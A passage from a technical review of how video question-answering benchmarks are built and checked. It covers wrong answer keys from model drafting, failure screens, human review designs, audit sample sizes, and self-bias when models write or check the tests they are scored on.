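Model-written text is a plausible cause, as Song and colleagues suggest, but the audit does not show this. It groups benchmarks by release date rather than comparing model-written ones with human-written ones. Release date is a poor substitute because the older group includes EgoSchema and HourVideo, which both relied heavily on language models. The trend is also uneven, with the typical benchmark's blind score 14 points above chance for 2023 releases, 8 for 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026. If model-written text were the main cause, the 2026 figure should be at least as high as the 2025 one.

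The samples are also small. If the 115 benchmarks are treated as a random sample, the 15-point difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 18 points. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as subject matter or how much of their text was in models' training data. Blind scores tended to be higher on benchmarks whose questions were more predictable to open language models. This could be because the questions were in the training data, or just because the wording was plain.

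Model-written questions can also depend strongly on the video. In the audit, the score on the model-written *VGenST-Bench* was 45.3% blind and 87.7% with 32 frames. A fair test of the explanation would compare blind scores on questions that people and models wrote about the same videos, with the same number of options and under the same rules.

### How failure screens collect wrong keys

A failure screen gives models the video as well and keeps the questions they get wrong. It appeals to benchmark builders because the remaining questions leave current models room to improve. Song and colleagues used one as part of their screening, removing questions that Qwen3-VL-2B answered correctly from 32 frames in the normal order. They also removed questions that the larger Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from text or a single frame. The full set of model tests removed 76% of the distinct questions.

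A model can fail an item either because the item is hard or because its key is wrong. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 items are sound and 100 have wrong keys, and that the models fail 30% of the sound items and 90% of those with wrong keys. The second rate is higher because a model that interprets the video correctly gives a different answer from the key, and a model that misinterprets it rarely makes the same mistake as the key. A screen that keeps only the items the models fail would keep 270 sound items and 90 with wrong keys, raising the share of wrong keys from 10% to 25%.

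In general, if a share *w* of the items have wrong keys, and models fail a share *F*ₛ of the sound items and *F*𝓌 of the wrongly keyed ones, the share of wrong keys after the screen is

*wF*𝓌 / [*wF*𝓌 + (1 − *w*)*F*ₛ]

Better models make this worse. They fail fewer sound items, but the wrong keys stay wrong:

| Sound items that models fail | Sound items kept | Wrong keys kept | Share with a wrong key |
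|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 540 | 90 | 14% |
| 30% | 270 | 90 | 25% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The screen therefore does the most harm to benchmarks that models have nearly solved, which are the ones builders have the strongest reason to screen. Requiring several models to fail an item makes the problem worse. If three models failed independently at the rates in the middle row, 24 sound items and 73 items with wrong keys would survive, so three-quarters of the finished benchmark would have wrong keys. Real models fail many of the same items, so more sound items would survive, but the share of wrong keys would still rise.

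Every model scores badly on a benchmark built this way. The low scores could come from a real weakness in the models or from mistakes in the benchmark, so builders who rely on the scores alone may wrongly conclude that they have found a weakness.

Wang and colleagues chose not to use a failure screen, so *VIRA-Bench* still includes the 442 questions that both validators got right. These questions lower the benchmark's average difficulty, but the validators are models from different companies, so their agreement with the recorded answers is some evidence that those answers are correct.

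### Whether blind filters do the same

A blind filter also keeps items that a model gets wrong, so it could raise the share of wrong keys in the same way. The number of items it removes limits the increase. If 10% of the keys were wrong beforehand and every removed item had a correct key, a filter that removed 10.6% of items, as in *VIRA-Bench*, would leave 11.2% of the remaining keys wrong. One that removed 42.58%, as in *K9-Bench*, would leave 17.4% wrong.

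The actual effect is probably smaller and can be the opposite. Without the video, a model chooses whatever sounds likely. If the synthesizer wrote a wrong key because it misread an unusual object, the key may sound unlikely, in which case the item passes the filter. But many wrong keys come from a model filling in what is likely instead of what the video shows. A synthesizer that misses the trip to the desk records that the cup is on the kitchen counter, and a blind model guesses the kitchen counter too. The filter then removes the item and its wrong key because the blind model's guess matched the key.

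Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and a blind test removes every item whose key a model picks without seeing the video. If the model picks the key on 35% of the 900 sound items and 20% of the wrongly keyed ones, the share of wrong keys rises from 10% to 12%. If it instead picks the key on 50% of the wrongly keyed items, the share falls to about 8%. A builder can find out which case applies by having people check samples of both the removed and the kept items.

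### Using failures to find suspect keys

The same test results are more useful for sorting items than for selecting them. A builder gives several models the video and compares their answers with the key. If at least one model picks the key and others don't, the item is fairly hard and its key has some independent support. If every model rejects the key, a person reviews the item. CodecCap has a two-phase filter based on this idea, which treats an item as suspect if every model disagrees with its key.

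Suppose a panel of three models unanimously disagrees with the key on 12% of the 900 correctly keyed items and 80% of the 100 wrongly keyed ones. That flags 188 items, of which 80 (43%) have wrong keys. Of the other 812, only 20 (2.5%) do. At five minutes per item, a person could check the flagged items in about 16 hours, compared with 83 hours for the full set. On most of the 20 wrongly keyed items that remain, at least one model makes the same mistake as the synthesizer, so adding a closely related model to the panel would leave more wrong keys undetected.

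Discarding all the suspect questions without checking them would also lower the share of wrong answer keys, but it would throw away 108 of the hardest valid questions. One example of what would be lost is a NaturalBench-Video question that Song and colleagues kept after screening. The video shows a butterfly's emergence in reverse, ending with the chrysalis alone, and the question asks what transformation is taking place. Nine open models, and Claude Opus 5 with a fixed set of frames, all chose the familiar version in which the insect becomes a butterfly. The answer key correctly gives the reverse, which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of Claude Opus 5 that could search the video all chose.

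Agreement among models on the same alternative answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that are wrong often choose the same wrong option, as Kim and colleagues found with text questions. Agreement should count for more when the models can search the video for evidence instead of relying on a few frames, but it still does not settle every case.

Another item that survived the screening uses about five minutes of video from a camera worn by someone walking through a furniture store. The question asks how many price tags the wearer has touched since closing a nightstand drawer, and the answer key is four. All three searching models answered one, Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames answered three, and none of the nine open models answered four. Claude Opus 5 had also done the audit's final check of the answer keys, so it approved four as the key but answered one and three when given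 the question. Someone would have to watch the video and count the tags to find out whether the key is wrong or the question is just very hard.

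## Human review of generated questions

A person who watches the video can find a wrong answer key that every model and rule has missed. How many wrong keys reviewers find depends partly on whether they can see the key. In many projects, the reviewer sees the question with its key and approves, edits or rejects it. In others, including *EgoEverything*, the reviewer watches the video and picks one of the options without seeing the key, and the builder keeps the question only if the reviewer's answer matches the key.

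### Approving a key or answering without it

In the coffee-cup example, the outdated key was "on the kitchen counter", and the frame at 5:20 showed the cup there. To a reviewer who saw both, the frame would seem to prove the key correct. A reviewer given only the question, the options and the question time of 16:40 would probably work backwards from about 16:40 and find the cup on the desk.

Invented but plausible rates show how much it can matter whether reviewers see the answer key. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items have wrong keys. Reviewers who see the key and decide whether to approve it reject 60% of the wrong keys and approve 95% of the correct ones. Reviewers who answer without seeing the key choose the recorded answer on 5% of the items with wrong keys and 90% of the items with correct keys.

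| | Approving a displayed key | Answering without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys that pass | 80 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Sound items that pass | 760 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| Share of kept items with a wrong key | 9.5% | 1.4% |

A reviewer who is asked to approve a question and its answer key has to notice when the key is wrong. If the reviewer instead answers the question without seeing the key, their answer will differ from a wrong key unless they choose the same wrong option. For example, a reviewer who gets 20% of five-option questions wrong, choosing at random among the four wrong options, would match a wrong key 5% of the time.

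That 5% is optimistic for footage that misleads both people and models. If reviewers answer 40% of the wrongly keyed items incorrectly, and 60% of those errors match the recorded answer, 48 wrong keys pass and 6.3% of the kept items are faulty. Having reviewers answer unaided still works better than having them approve the recorded answer, but by a much smaller margin.

Unaided answering also discards more good questions, 80 instead of 40 in this example, and they tend to be the hard ones. It often misses ambiguous questions too. If "on the desk" and "beside the keyboard" are both true, the reviewer picks the recorded answer about half the time, and the question passes. An approving reviewer could catch the ambiguity by comparing every option with the footage, but an unaided reviewer needs a way to report that two answers fit.

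A builder can recover most of the lost questions by sending mismatches to a second person. In the example, 190 of the 270 mismatched questions have wrong keys and 80 are sound. The second person sees both answers, without being told which came from the model, and decides from the footage. The builder can also then correct a wrong key instead of discarding the question, which matters when good questions are expensive to write.

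### How model suggestions affect reviewers

The best direct evidence on displayed answers comes from a text annotation task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, most of them about health and vaccine decisions in New York, and marked which themes from a fixed list applied. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text below the excerpt or already highlighted in the form.

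The suggestions did not speed up annotation. On the New York excerpts, workers averaged 54 seconds per annotation without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. Workers who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels that workers chose. For each excerpt, Schroeder and colleagues took the labels chosen by at least three of five workers. Groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of the suggested labels, compared with 40% for groups that didn't see them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. One theme, people basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared in four of 200 excerpts without the suggestions and 19 with them.

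These labels made the models look better. The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and superfluous labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against those of the workers it had assisted. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's output was identical in both comparisons, so its whole gain came from the change in the workers' labels.

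The labeling tasks were subjective, and unaided workers often disagreed about which themes applied. Some of the shift toward suggested labels may therefore be people accepting a defensible label they had not thought of. A video question such as whether a cup is on a desk has a right answer, so a suggestion should sway reviewers less. But the excerpts averaged about 600 characters, and a worker could reread one in seconds. Checking an answer against a 25-minute recording takes far more effort, which gives a reviewer more reason to accept a plausible one. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on video questions, though a benchmark builder would need only a few hundred draft questions and two groups of reviewers.

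Agreement among reviewers is also poor evidence that an answer key is right if they all saw it before answering. In the experiment, all five workers chose the same suggested label 8% of the time when unaided and 38% when the form highlighted it.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) relabelled short texts in 11 languages for the language-learning company Duolingo. To keep a model's output from influencing the first human judgment, annotators judged each text before anyone considered that output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where model and annotator disagreed and a random selection of the rest, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The same order would work for video, and the model's answer would still help to choose what to check twice.

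### Review time and yield in EgoEverything

Tang and colleagues had 12 trained annotators answer the *EgoEverything* questions without seeing the answer key. Annotators could fix small problems and mark badly flawed questions as invalid. They labelled about 21,600 questions in 400 hours, or about 67 seconds per question.

Every question comes at least three minutes after the frame it is based on, so an annotator with 67 seconds can't watch all the footage in between at normal speed. An annotator who takes the same shortcut as the model and skips to the first clear view of the cup will answer "on the kitchen counter" and confirm the outdated answer key without having seen the model's answer.

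Assigning annotators whole recordings rather than individual questions would help. The finished benchmark has a little over 100 hours of footage, so watching it all once would take about a quarter of the 400 hours and leave 50 seconds for each question. An annotator who has just watched the whole recording knows that the wearer carried the cup to the desk. But one person's misunderstanding can then affect dozens of questions about the same video, so a second person should answer a sample of them.

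The published rates do not quite match the published total. Annotators adopted about 70% of the questions, which would leave 15,120. The rule-based and blind filters passed around 50%, which would reduce that to 7,560, but Tang and colleagues describe the benchmark as having "over 5,000" items. The gap is harder to explain because the rule-based filter ran before the annotators. If the 50% covers both filters together, more than half of the adopted questions should have survived the blind filter. If each filter had passed half and both had run after adoption, only 3,780 would be left.

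Two explanations fit the numbers fairly well. The 21,600 may count labels rather than distinct questions. At one and a half labels per question, there were 14,400 questions, and the two rates then give 5,040. Alternatively, "adopted" may mean only that the annotator did not mark the question as invalid, with the comparison against the key as a separate step. In that case, about two-thirds of the annotators' answers must have matched the key. The difference matters because the second explanation means that a human viewer did not choose the key's answer for about a third of the usable questions. The builders could show which explanation is right by publishing the number of items left after each step.

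The human accuracy of 83.5% is puzzling for a similar reason. The pipeline kept only questions on which the annotator's answer matched the key, so those answers would score 100% on the finished benchmark. The 83.5% must have been measured differently, perhaps during the review, before the mismatched questions were removed. It would fit a 70% adoption rate if annotators had marked about 16% of the questions as invalid and matched the key on 83.5% of the others. In that case, it is misleading to compare the figure with the models' scores, because it was not measured on the finished benchmark.

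Alternatively, annotators may have answered finished items that someone else had reviewed. In that case, 16.5% of their answers contradict a key that an earlier annotator had confirmed. Most of these mismatches may be slips by hurried annotators, but some probably come from wrong keys, and the average doesn't show how many. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro's 63.1% would still be biased towards people, because an item entered the benchmark only if a person agreed with its key, while no model given the video had to agree with it.

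### More time per question, and more corrections

*GLaVE-Cap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GLaVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests how much detail a video caption contains. It has 55 videos, which average 85.5 seconds and have about 118 questions each. GPT-4o wrote the questions from generated captions. Reviewers then saw each question with its answer and revised or removed the faulty ones. The review took 230 hours and left 6,491 questions.

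The 230 hours average 128 seconds per retained question, enough to rewatch the whole clip with 40 seconds left. Reviewers spent less time on each draft if they removed many, and some of the hours went to other checks. The footage totals only 78 minutes, so reviewers spent about 176 hours per hour of video, compared with about four in *EgoEverything*. Approving an answer is a weaker check than answering the question unaided, but a reviewer who can replay everything relevant has a much better chance of noticing an error.

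Some of the review was meant to prevent ambiguity. One GLaVE-Bench question asks where the person in the background is relative to a man exercising. The person is directly behind the man in one scene and on the left in another, and in most of the other scenes there is nobody else. Each such question therefore comes with a short hint, such as "A man is doing sit-ups", and reviewers checked that each hint identified one scene without revealing the answer.

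*Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) presents EC-Bench, a benchmark in which people and models list or count things in 152 videos, each longer than half an hour, without answer options. A typical question is how many yellow cards the referee shows in an entire match. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions, the answers and the timestamps of the evidence. Fourteen annotators from a professional company checked the drafts, and a second annotator checked each result.

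Human reviewers had to correct 60.9% of the generated question-answer pairs. They fixed wrong counts, missed instances and things counted twice, but they also shifted the start or end of evidence clips and dropped unclear questions, so 60.9% is not the share of wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drafted the pairs, later gave the right count on only 24% of the finished counting questions, the best result of any model tested, so it is not surprising that so many of its drafts needed work.

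The three projects are hard to compare on rates alone, because "not adopted" and "corrected" mean different things.

| | EgoEverything | GLaVE-Bench | EC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | Over 100 hours | 1.3 hours | About 144 hours |
| Reviewers see the drafted answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reported effort | 400 hours, 12 people | 230 hours | 14 people, two per item |
| Finished questions | Over 5,000 | 6,491 | 1,699 |
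| Reported outcome of review | About 70% adopted | Not comparable | 60.9% corrected |

EC-Bench shows why repairing drafts can be worth the money. A drafting model makes the most mistakes when counting across an hour of video, which is also where a benchmark is most informative. Three-fifths of the drafts needed a correction, and discarding them would probably have left the easiest ones.

People's answers can differ from the key even when two careful annotators produced it. Tsuchiya and colleagues had volunteers answer a random sample of 117 finished questions, and their answers matched the key on 83% of the counting questions. As with *EgoEverything*, the remaining 17% includes the volunteers' mistakes and any errors left in the key.

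### Sending people only the disputed items

Reviewing 21,600 draft questions at five minutes each would take 1,800 hours, so many benchmark builders use models to select a subset for people to check.

*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 11,838 open-ended questions and answers about 2,067 videos. GPT-4o drafted them from descriptions that people had already corrected against the footage. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each scored every draft's question, answer and evidence out of ten, and accepted the draft if the total was at least 25. If the two models agreed on whether to accept a draft, their verdict stood; otherwise, a person decided.

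This saves a lot of work and still puts people where they find many faults. Its weakness is the shared error, which both models accept and nobody reviews. With the 1,000 invented drafts and the catch rates from the earlier example of two checks, the models' verdicts would be:

| | Both accept | They disagree | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound items | 648 | 144 | 8 |
| Slips | 1 | 18 | 81 |
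| Shared errors | 81 | 18 | 1 |

People review the 180 disputed items. If they judge every one correctly, the benchmark ends up with 792 sound items and 82 with wrong answer keys, an error rate of 9.4%. The reviewers find 36 faults, more than the 20 or so they would find in a random sample of 180 items that both models accepted. But reviewing only the disputed items does not reveal the 82 wrong keys among the accepted ones.

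Huang and colleagues added a random audit that can find such errors. After the screening, annotators compared 1,000 pairs with the original videos. They accepted 932 as they were, made small repairs to 24 and removed 44. The removed pairs had questions that could not be answered from the video, answers that contradicted the video or evidence that didn't support the answer.

The audit cleaned only the pairs it covered, and it did not cover about 10,900 of the finished pairs. If the audit's invalid rate holds for those pairs, about 480 of them are invalid, though sampling error means the number could be between about 360 and 640. The true rate may also differ because the audit was designed to balance the three video sources, while one source supplied nearly three-quarters of the videos. If that source's questions are better or worse than the others, the estimate needs to weight each source's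 rate by its share of the benchmark.

The auditors saw the reference answer and its evidence, so the 4.4% fault rate is probably too low as well. If they caught 60% of the faults, as in the approval example, the real rate was about 7.3%. An audit in which people answer each question before seeing the reference answer would cost more per item, but it would be a better use of a thousand checks.

### What the VIRA-Bench audit can support

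Wang and colleagues had three experts in education and language teaching audit 360 of the 1,326 *VIRA-Bench* questions left after model screening. The experts saw the clip, the transcript and the recorded answer. They accepted 340 questions unchanged, reworded 16 and removed four (1.1%).

With so few faults, the usual margin of error works badly and nearly reaches zero. The Wilson interval is better suited to small counts. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n*, its 95% limits are

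[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Four of the 360 audited items were bad enough to remove, which gives an estimated rate of about 0.4% to 2.8%. Wang and colleagues apply the upper limit to all 1,322 finished items and conclude that fewer than 37 are defective. But the experts had already dealt with the items they audited, so the estimate should apply only to the other 966, of which between four and 27 would be bad enough to remove.

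However, the researchers chose 60 of the 360 questions because they looked risky, and two of the four removals came from that group. The other 300 were sampled at random, so they are a fairer guide to the unaudited questions. Two of them were removed, which gives an interval of 0.2% to 2.4% for the removal rate. The experts also reworded ten of the 300, so roughly 30 of the unaudited questions probably have similar repairable faults.

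These figures describe what experts noticed while looking at the answer key. Of the four questions removed, two lacked visual evidence, one had an ambiguous answer and one tested a different skill from the one intended. None was removed for a plainly wrong answer. However, when three experts answered 200 of the finished questions without the key, they individually matched it on 85% to 88.5%. Their majority vote matched it on 91% and did not match it on the other 18 questions.

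Wang and colleagues reasonably use the 91% as a human reference score, but the experts' answers could also have been used to check the key. The experts may well have been wrong on most of the 18 questions where they disagreed with the key. But if the key was wrong on just six of them, the rate of wrong keys would be 3%, which is above the top of the interval from the audit. Someone could check these questions by watching the 18 clips, each less than a minute long.

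### How large an audit needs to be

A builder who wants to state an error limit should set it before choosing the sample size. If a share *L* of the items were faulty, a random sample of *n* would contain no faults with probability (1 − *L*)*ⁿ*. For a limit of 2%, that probability falls below 5% at 149 items. So if people check 149 randomly chosen items and find no faults, the builder can state with 95% confidence that less than 2% of the benchmark is faulty. Dividing three by the limit gives nearly the same sample size.

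Most audits do find something, and each fault raises the number of items needed:

| Faults found | For a 5% limit | For a 2% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 4 | 181 | 456 | 913 |

The random part of the *VIRA-Bench* audit, with two removals in 300, narrowly fails a 2% limit. A builder should choose a row before starting, because someone who keeps adding items until the audit passes will sometimes accept a benchmark that is worse than the limit.

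These sample sizes assume that the auditors catch every fault. If they catch only 60%, a 2% limit on the fault rate they find means a 3.3% limit on the actual rate. To support an actual limit of 2%, the builder has to show that auditors would find faults in fewer than 1.2% of items, which takes a sample of 249 items in which they find none. The builder can measure the catch rate by planting faults, as in the trial for validators. This involves mixing a few dozen items with known wrong keys into the auditors' normal work and counting how many they flag.

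Questions about the same video also tend to be faulty together, since one misread scene can cause errors in several of them. If an audit takes *m* questions from each video and their faults have a correlation of *r*, it needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many items as it would if the faults were independent. With ten questions per video and a correlation of 0.1, the 299 items needed for a 1% limit rise to about 570. Taking one question from each video avoids this increase but slows the audit, because reviewers have to watch more footage.

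A random audit of rejected items is also useful. Otherwise nobody looks at the drafts that both models rejected, and if many of them are sound, the builder is spending money on checks that remove good questions.

### Checking human labels as well

Human labels and human corrections can both be wrong. When Piercy and colleagues had people relabel LVBench in 2026, 20.5% of the answer keys changed (about 318 of 1,549). The relabellers also reworded questions, answers or distractors in more than 30% of the items. LVBench dates from 2024, so researchers had been comparing models on the old keys for about two years.

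The 20.5% figure shows that a well-known benchmark can need correction on a scale that would fail any of the audits above. It would be the error rate of human annotators only if people had written the original keys unaided, or of models only if models had written them. The number of changed keys doesn't show who wrote the originals. Some keys may also have changed because their questions were rewritten, rather than because the keys were wrong.

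The new keys need the same scrutiny as the old ones. Suppose relabellers correct 90% of the wrong keys but also change 5% of the right ones. If they change 20.5% of the keys in total, about 18% were wrong to begin with. The share of wrong keys would fall to nearly 6%, but most of the keys that are wrong in the new edition would have been right in the old one.

How relabellers work also affects which errors remain. If they see the old key, they will probably leave too many mistakes uncorrected. If they see a strong model's answer, their corrections may shift towards that model's answers, as the crowdworkers' labels did in the experiment with GPT-4. If they review only the items on which a model disagrees with the key, they will correct the errors that lowered that model's score but miss the ones that raised it.

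New reviewers could check the relabelling by answering about 150 of the changed items and 150 of the unchanged ones, without seeing the old or new answer key or knowing which group an item belongs to. If the relabelling is right, their answers on the changed items should match the new key far more often than the old one. Mismatches on the unchanged items would show where the relabellers may have left a wrong answer in place.

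## What wrong answer keys do to scores and rankings

The effect of wrong keys on a model's score depends on three quantities: the share of items with wrong keys (*e*), the model's accuracy on the sound items (*a*) and its chance of choosing the recorded answer when that answer is wrong (*m*). The model's expected score is then

measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

### Two equal models with different scores

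Suppose 10% of the answer keys are wrong and two models each get 70% of the correctly keyed items right, which gives each of them 63 points out of 100. The first model is closely related to the synthesizer and repeats its mistakes on 60% of the miskeyed items, which adds 6 points and brings its score to 69. The second model chooses the wrong key on 15% of those items and scores 64.5. A model would have that 15% rate on five-option items if it found the true answer 40% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the other four options.

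The 4.5-point gap comes entirely from the wrong keys. In general, the gap between two models is

(1 − *e*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *e*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

so the synthesizer's relative could be five points worse on the sound items and still tie. If someone corrected every key, the unrelated model would score 67%. Its rival could do no better than that, because it picks the true answer on at most 40% of the items that had wrong keys.

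As in LVBench, wrong keys also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. A flawless model has an *a* of 100% and an *m* of zero, so it scores 1 − *e*, or 90% here. A model that gets 96% of the sound items right and repeats 60% of the synthesizer's errors scores 92.4%, which ranks it above the flawless one. Such reversals become more likely as models improve, because the real differences between them shrink while the wrong keys remain.

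Adding questions written by the same pipeline leaves the 4.5-point gap between the two equal models in place while shrinking its margin of error. With 300 items, the margin is about 7.5 points, so a careful reader would ignore the gap. With 5,000 items, the margin falls to 1.8 points, and the same gap looks like solid evidence that one model is better.

### Self-bias in text benchmarks

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from text benchmarks. In *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven language models wrote benchmarks and then took one another's tests. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek.

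Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so raw scores on them are not comparable. The researchers therefore compute a relative score by dividing a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. A model's self-bias is its relative score on its own benchmark minus its relative score on a human-made one. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics, where the human-made benchmark was MATH, and 0.058 in language understanding, where it was MMLU-Pro.

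These figures are ratios, not accuracy points. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 points, and one of 0.058 equals about 3.5. In the example above, a model related to the synthesizer scores 69% and a rival scores 64.5%, although the two are equal. The ratio is 1.07, which would be a self-bias of 0.07, so the bias in the example is about as severe as what Yuan and colleagues found.

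Some of the models had probably seen the human benchmarks in training. A statistical test flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Prior exposure raises a model's relative score on the human benchmark, which makes its self-bias look smaller. It doesn't affect the average self-bias, because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on the human benchmark average exactly 1 regardless of which models had seen it. The average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics therefore means that models scored about 10% above the group's average on the tests they wrote.

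Yuan and colleagues then looked for the causes by letting the model contribute one ingredient of the benchmark at a time:

| Possible cause | What the model contributes | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Rewords human questions, with human answers kept | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Question domain | Writes questions, which o3-mini rewords and answers | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
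| Wrong labels | Answers human questions, and its answers become the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |

Wrong keys are the largest cause of self-bias in both subjects. The percentages are approximate because they are shares of the sum of the three effects, which exceeds the total self-bias by a third in mathematics and a fifth in language understanding. OpenAI's o3-mini also replaced human annotators in the question-domain test, where its mistakes could have affected the result. The wrong-label test didn't need a replacement because it used human questions with human answers for comparison.

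The paper also includes a proof that, averaged over a group of models, a model's expected score is at least as high when the test is labelled with its own answers as when the labels are drawn from the whole group. Suppose a question has two options, and one model picks A 80% of the time while another picks it 20% of the time. Two answers from the same model agree 68% of the time, compared with 32% for answers from different models. A model with consistent habits therefore tends to agree with its own key whether or not the key is right.

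None of this involves video, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. A model that writes video benchmarks probably produces more wrong answer keys than these models did, which would increase the effect. But it will gain little over its rivals if they receive the same sparse frames and share most of its mistakes.

### Three repairs and a weighted pool

Yuan and colleagues designed one repair for each cause:

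- For question domain, every generator sees the topic lists that all the generators proposed, and draws up its own list from the combined set.
- For style, a randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- For wrong labels, all the generators answer each question. The original author then reads their answers and reasoning and decides on the key again.

The last step combines the repaired benchmarks into one. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's average score across all the benchmarks. It then gives more weight to benchmarks whose scores correlate well with those averages, recalculates the averages and repeats until the weights settle. The finished benchmark takes questions from each generator in proportion to its weight.

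Averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The results for mathematics, with the better of the two generation methods, show which steps mattered:

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
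| With the three repairs | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Repaired and pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Repaired and pooled by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Most of the improvement came from pooling. o3-mini judged that the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, so about one key in nine was still wrong. Pooling spreads the advantage from those errors among seven models instead of giving it to one, but a model that answered every question correctly would still score only about 89% by that estimate, compared with about 88% before.

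Self-bias in the equally weighted pool fell from 0.031 to 0.008 when the researchers increased the number of generators from three to seven and kept the total number of questions fixed. It stayed at about 0.021 when they increased the number of questions per subtask from 50 to 200.

The weighting treats agreement with the other benchmarks as a sign of quality, so a benchmark that avoids a mistake shared by most of the generators can lose weight. Self-bias doesn't reveal shared mistakes either, because it compares a model with other models. An error that all of them repeat equally often inflates every score and leaves the ratio unchanged. Since models often choose the same wrong option, a self-bias close to zero is poor evidence that the keys are right.

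### Tests on images and video

Three multimodal projects checked whether the model that wrote the questions, or its family, had an advantage, and none found a clear one. All three had ways of keeping out wrong answer keys, and none could have detected an effect of a few points from such keys.

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify why a character in a sequence of story images acts as they do. Grok and Gemini models wrote some of the answer options, and the eight models on the leaderboard include one from each family. Those two averaged 5.9 points more than the other six in exact-match accuracy, but they may just be better models. The researchers therefore compared the pair's lead on tasks with model-written options with its lead on tasks whose options are standard psychological categories. With model-written options, the lead was 0.8 points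 larger in exact-match accuracy (95% interval −0.4 to 2.0) but 2.0 points smaller in F1, which gives partial credit.

That interval accounts for the choice of stories but not the choice of models. The difference between the two kinds of task ranges from 25 points worse on the model-written options for Llama-4-Maverick to nine points better for Phi-3.5-Vision. With only two models in the generator group, an advantage would have to reach roughly 20 points to stand out from that variation. More importantly, the test can't detect an advantage from wrong keys, because human annotators chose the correct answers. It can detect an advantage from familiar wording, which was a minor cause in the text experiments.

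Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the counting benchmark EC-Bench, and people then heavily corrected it. Tsuchiya and colleagues argue from the rankings that this did not favor Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in counting, with 23.7%, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were within about a point. In listing items it came only sixth, with an F1 of 23.2% against 30.0% for GPT-5. The paper also says GPT models lead in five of the six counting categories, but its results table shows them ahead in three and Gemini models in the other three.

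Rankings can't show whether drafting the questions helped Gemini 2.5 Pro without an estimate of where it would have placed on questions from another source. If drafting had added four points to its counting score, it would have scored 19.7% without that help and placed sixth, and the published table would look the same. In the listing task, even a six-point boost would not have brought it level with GPT-5. A small share of wrong keys also matters more when scores are this low. If 5% of the keys were wrong and the drafting model repeated 60% of those mistakes, it would gain three points, an eighth of its total. Tsuchiya and colleagues say that a proper test would regenerate some of the questions with other models, and leave that for later work.

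*Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most direct comparison of a model's accuracy on questions it wrote and on questions by other models. The researchers used Qwen, GPT and Gemini models to build a benchmark of 30,000 questions that combine still images with outside knowledge. They made the comparison for one of the evaluated models and found no statistically significant improvement on its own questions, but they don't name the model or give the scores or the number of questions.

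Without those details, readers can't work out how large an effect the test could have detected. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the difference between groups has a margin of error of about ten points with 200 questions in each group, and about four with 1,000. The comparison also doesn't adjust for difficulty, so a model's real advantage could be hidden if it writes harder questions than its rivals do. The advantage was probably small in this benchmark, because many of the answers come from Wikidata rather than from a model, and experts who worked out 900 answers from the supporting evidence agreed with 98.7% of the keys. If 1.3% of keys are wrong, even the 45-point difference in *m* from the worked example would add only 0.6 points.

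These results are consistent with the idea that human review and outside facts remove most of the self-bias. They are little reason to trust a benchmark whose answer key comes from a model's unreviewed reading of video.

A stronger test would have two models write questions about the same videos and then answer both sets. Comparing the models on the same videos cancels out most differences in difficulty. If each model gains 4.5 points on its own questions, the gap between them will differ by nine points from one set to the other. With about 850 questions in each set, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

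### A model that checks the key and takes the test

Checking keys can favour a model as well as writing them. When Song and colleagues selected the 840 hardest items from their audited benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 compared the keys of the 3,000 hardest candidates with the video frames. Claude Opus 5 also appears in the results:

| Test-taker | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with video tools | 79.3% |
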